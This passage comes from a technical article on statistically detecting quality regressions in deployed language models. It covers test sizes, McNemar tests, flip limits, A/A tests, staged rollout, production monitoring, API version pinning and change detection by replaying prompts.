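
A little arithmetic shows why average scores are slow to reveal faults like these:

fall in the average = (share of requests affected) × (fall among the affected requests)

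Suppose a service normally succeeds on 70% of requests, and a bug affects 0.8% of requests and makes all of them fail. The success rate then falls by 0.8% × 70 = 0.56 percentage points. The real effect was probably smaller, since misdirected requests didn't always fail. Anthropic also notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to detect in a test that scores only the final result.

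### How large a test has to be

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examines tests of language software, describes 80% as a common minimum.

Suppose the deployed version answers 70% of prompts correctly and the candidate 67%. The team wants 80% power and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard deviations. If each version gets different prompts, the number needed is

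prompts per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

Giving both versions the same prompts is far more efficient, because some prompts are hard for every model and that difficulty cancels out. Only prompts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a difference. If these make up 10% of the total, a three-point fall means that 6.5% of answers go from right to wrong and 3.5% go the other way. A formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

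shared prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 865

With 865 prompts, the team would expect to lose about 56 right answers and gain about 30. McNemar's test, the standard one for this situation, compares the two counts:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (56 − 30)² / (56 + 30) = 7.9

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of prompts needed depends on the 10% of prompts where the two versions differ in correctness, as well as on the three-point difference. If that 10% were 20%, the same test would need about 1,740 prompts. A recipe whose runs agree more often therefore has another advantage, because a smaller test can detect a real fault in the next version.

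Detecting a fall of one percentage point takes about 7,800 prompts run on both versions, even if the versions' results differ on only 10% of them. Nolan's article cites an analysis by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. A gap that small would mean little without thousands of tasks. The analysis also compares two models, so it can't show whether a bug in Claude Code had made either of them worse.

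Power calculators can lead users to test too few prompts. A comparison of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results needs 1,028 shared prompts. Kotawala found that with three of five common formulas and tools, users get 515 if they multiply the figure for separate prompts by 1 minus the correlation. The tools aren't wrong, but their figure covers the variance of only one of the two models.

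Three other complications call for a larger test:

- **Many comparisons.** When a team checks 20 user groups, the simplest correction for the extra false alarms divides the 5% by 20, which raises the 865 prompts to about 1,650. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies a less wasteful correction to every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report.
- **Related prompts.** Ten questions about one document provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and looked at the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably. The number rose to six after an adjustment for the 14 subjects that the questions fall into.
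- **Random token choices.** These add to the number of prompts on which two versions differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for tests in which each model answers each question several times.

A test that is large enough overall may still include too few of the cases that matter most. In the earlier clinic examples, if 5% of the 865 prompts describe new symptoms, that is only about 43 prompts, too few to reliably detect even a ten-point fall. Dangerous kinds of error therefore need their own test sets.

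### Rules for release

A common release rule is that the new version must show no significant drop. This rewards small tests, since a test with 50 prompts will rarely find a significant drop in anything. A better rule sets the largest acceptable fall and requires the evidence to exclude anything worse. Suppose the candidate loses 43 right answers and gains 43 on 865 shared prompts. The measured change is zero, with a margin of error of

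1.96 × √(43 + 43) / 865 = 2.1 percentage points

Although the measured change is zero, the candidate passes if the clinic's limit is three points and fails if it is one. In the second case, the clinic needs to test more prompts and may not need a better model.

The clinic should also limit negative flips, with a stricter limit for more harmful ones. The limits below are invented. Each is a percentage of the messages of that kind that the old model got right. The last column shows how many such messages the clinic has to test, without finding any flips, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit.

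| Severity | New mistake | Limit | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Urgent message about new symptoms now marked routine | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Moderate | Urgent question about medication now marked routine | 1% | 299 |
| Minor | Routine message now marked urgent | 3% | 99 |

If testing finds one severe flip, the clinic needs about 4,740 messages to support the same limit. Few clinics have that many labelled examples of urgent symptoms. A clinic with too few can openly accept a looser limit or add a safeguard, such as having a nurse read every message that mentions chest pain.

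The same-recipe baseline shows whether a limit is achievable. In Xie and colleagues' BERT experiments, the baseline was 4.31% negative flips, so a limit of 3% would reject a typical rerun of the same model. Another candidate trained the same way would pass largely by luck, so it makes more sense to change the recipe or distil from the old model. If a candidate has far more flips than the baseline, something in the update caused the extra flips, and engineers can look for it.

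But matching the baseline is not enough to justify release. If ordinary retraining makes the model classify urgent messages as routine, the weekly retraining was already unsafe, and a candidate that only matches it is unsafe too.

If a team chooses which of several copies to release by picking the one with the fewest severe flips, it should confirm the choice on messages it didn't use to make it. The team should also consider how much the copies vary and the results of the stress tests when it decides.

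### Comparing a version with itself

Offline tests can't show how people respond to a new version, so companies use A/B tests, which give two randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compare the results. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version. Any difference between them must come from chance or a flaw in the experiment.

At the 5% level, about one A/A comparison in 20 should look significant. A much higher rate means that the analysis underestimates the noise. A frequent cause is treating all requests as independent when many come from the same person. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between one user's results is r, the true variance is larger than the naive one by a factor of

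1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. A nominal false-alarm rate of 5% then becomes about 25%, so about one in four releases that changed nothing would appear to have helped or harmed users. The team can fix this by analysing one average per user.

An A/A test with identical weights measures the noise from users and serving, but not the effect of retraining. A team that retrains regularly can also serve the two groups models from two training runs of the same recipe, which measures the same-recipe baseline on live traffic. That baseline helps show whether an apparent 1% gain in clicks is likely to persist after the next retraining.

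### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a new version first serves a small share of users and then gradually more. The amount of traffic at each stage determines how small a change the team can detect. A stage with 1% of a million daily requests collects 10,000 a day. The two versions serve different users, so the formula for separate prompts applies. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67% takes 3,760 requests per version, which the stage collects in less than a day. Detecting the fall of 0.56 points in the earlier example takes about 106,000 per version, or almost 11 days. These figures assume that the team can tell whether an answer was right. On live traffic, it usually has to infer this from weaker signs such as complaints or repeated questions.

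Some faults also take time to appear. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a brief trial with new sessions would not have triggered it. Anthropic now plans soak periods for changes that might reduce quality, keeping each change in limited use long enough for slow problems to appear. Two unrelated experiments had also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and Anthropic will have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets.

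A staged rollout is not enough by itself. Anthropic was already trying changes on small groups of users before the 2025 incident. One of the most damaging steps was a change to how it distributed traffic, which would not normally count as a model release. Release rules therefore also have to cover changes to routing, number formats, compilers and prompts. Where possible, a team should introduce such changes one at a time and keep a small group of users on the old configuration for a while. If quality then declines for everyone except that group, the cause is among the recent changes.

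The team should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback to the previous version, because an argument about whether a drop in quality is real can last for weeks. In 2025, Anthropic reversed the token-selection change for Sonnet 4 even though it had failed to reproduce the bug on that model. This was sensible because reverting had little downside and proving the fault would have taken much longer.

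To return to an earlier version, a company needs the old weights, software, settings and prompts in working order, and it should rehearse the procedure. Older code can also contain protections that no one remembers. In the 2025 incident, the approximate method had been faulty all along, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault.

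### Continuous tests on the production servers

A test on a separate machine can't detect a fault in the way live requests reach the servers. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a monitor has to send 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching an affected server at least once. If the fault affects 16% of requests, 18 are enough. Each test request should start a new session to keep the requests independent, because follow-up messages tend to go to the same server.

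Frequent tests produce frequent false alarms. With one test an hour at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

Engineers would soon start ignoring the alarms. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but slow detection. It also helps to have an initial alarm that takes little compute and triggers a larger test before an engineer is called at night. Kotawala also describes tests that remain valid however often someone looks at the results, but they roughly double the threshold for declaring a difference.

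User reports remain necessary. In both incidents, users reported problems before the company's own tests found any. A team can make these reports more useful by recording the model version, server type and configuration with every answer, so it can check whether complaints cluster around a particular one.

### Buying a model through an API

Many services send requests to another company's model through an API. The architect of such a service can't retrain the model or inspect the servers, and may not be able to fine-tune several copies. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing users of its self-serve fine-tuning won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, and most others already can't.

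The architect still controls the choice of version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change. Since the 4.6 generation, this includes IDs without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, which customers often mistake for a pointer to the latest version. For some earlier models, a short name like claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer to the newest dated version, so a service that needs stability should use the full dated ID.

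The promise doesn't cover the router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks tokens. Anthropic warns that updates to these can cause minor differences in behaviour. The differences can also be major. In the 2025 incident, a customer who had fixed the version of Sonnet 4 could still have had requests sent to the wrong servers. At its peak, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

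Providers promise even less about repeatable answers:

- OpenAI used to offer a seed, together with a "fingerprint" that identified the configuration of its servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* explains how to use both to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. But OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the same interface, now marks both as deprecated, meaning that customers should stop relying on them. A developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found no seed setting at all in the newer Responses interface.
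- Google still promises no more than a "best effort" with a fixed seed, and Google's *Content generation parameters* warns of some variation even at a temperature of zero.
- Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are both the same.

An intermediary can also drop a setting without warning. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting in requests to Claude Opus 4.7.

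### Replaying the same prompts

A customer who can't prevent changes to the model can still detect them by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, with a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost.

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to candidate tokens. Some providers return them for the leading candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this many times and compare two periods:

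difference = average over tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

Because of batch effects, the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. To measure this, Chauvin and colleagues compared five open models with themselves 1,000 times each, which amounts to an A/A test. They then compared each model with 58 altered versions, some of which had only a single step of extra training. An altered model gave a larger difference than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. For a method that uses 100 algebra questions, the figure was 87.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the one-letter check may not be more accurate, but it is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with one letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

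Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from 10 providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Each provider runs its own copy of these models with its own software, so public weights don't guarantee a stable service. There were no suspected changes in OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average, so they may have missed smaller changes. They also could not confirm the 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

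Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Where a provider returns only text, *You've Changed* (2025) offers a slower alternative. The method has a model write many texts from fixed prompts, measures characteristics of each text, and tests whether the distributions of those characteristics have shifted.

An alarm from either method shows that something has changed, but the change may not matter. For example, a single training step may be detectable without affecting any customer. The architect should therefore also replay prompts from the live service and compare the decisions. Suppose a company replays 300 such prompts every night, and in a normal week 2% of the decisions, or 6, differ from one night to the next, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. A night with 18 changed decisions is almost five standard deviations above normal and justifies a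 full test against known answers.

### Software that tolerates variation

Since a purchased model's answers will vary somewhat, the software around it should not depend on exact wording. It can check that the output's format is valid, query the model again if it isn't, and treat "£20" and "20 pounds" as the same answer. Where a score threshold determines the outcome, a person can review cases close to it.

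Storing decisions is often better than trying to reproduce them. If a customer asks twice whether a refund is due, the service can look up its earlier decision instead of running the model again. This keeps answers consistent even if the servers aren't deterministic, but the service also needs a way to correct stored mistakes. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, the software should require a separate check even if the model seems consistent.

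Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer corrects only some errors. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake the model makes on most attempts, such as Gemini's mistake about one chemical substance in the test by Tunctürk and colleagues.

### When the provider retires a version

Fixing the version only delays replacement, because providers eventually retire their models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. In June 2026 it announced that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on 11 December, exactly six months later. Google publishes retirement dates too, and a request to a retired model typically returns an error.

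The customer can send the same new prompts to both versions only during the notice period, so the test with 865 shared prompts is possible only then. Afterwards, the customer can compare the new version only with stored answers from the old one. It should keep those answers, and the test itself, on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted platform for such tests to shut down on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the model's own shutdown.
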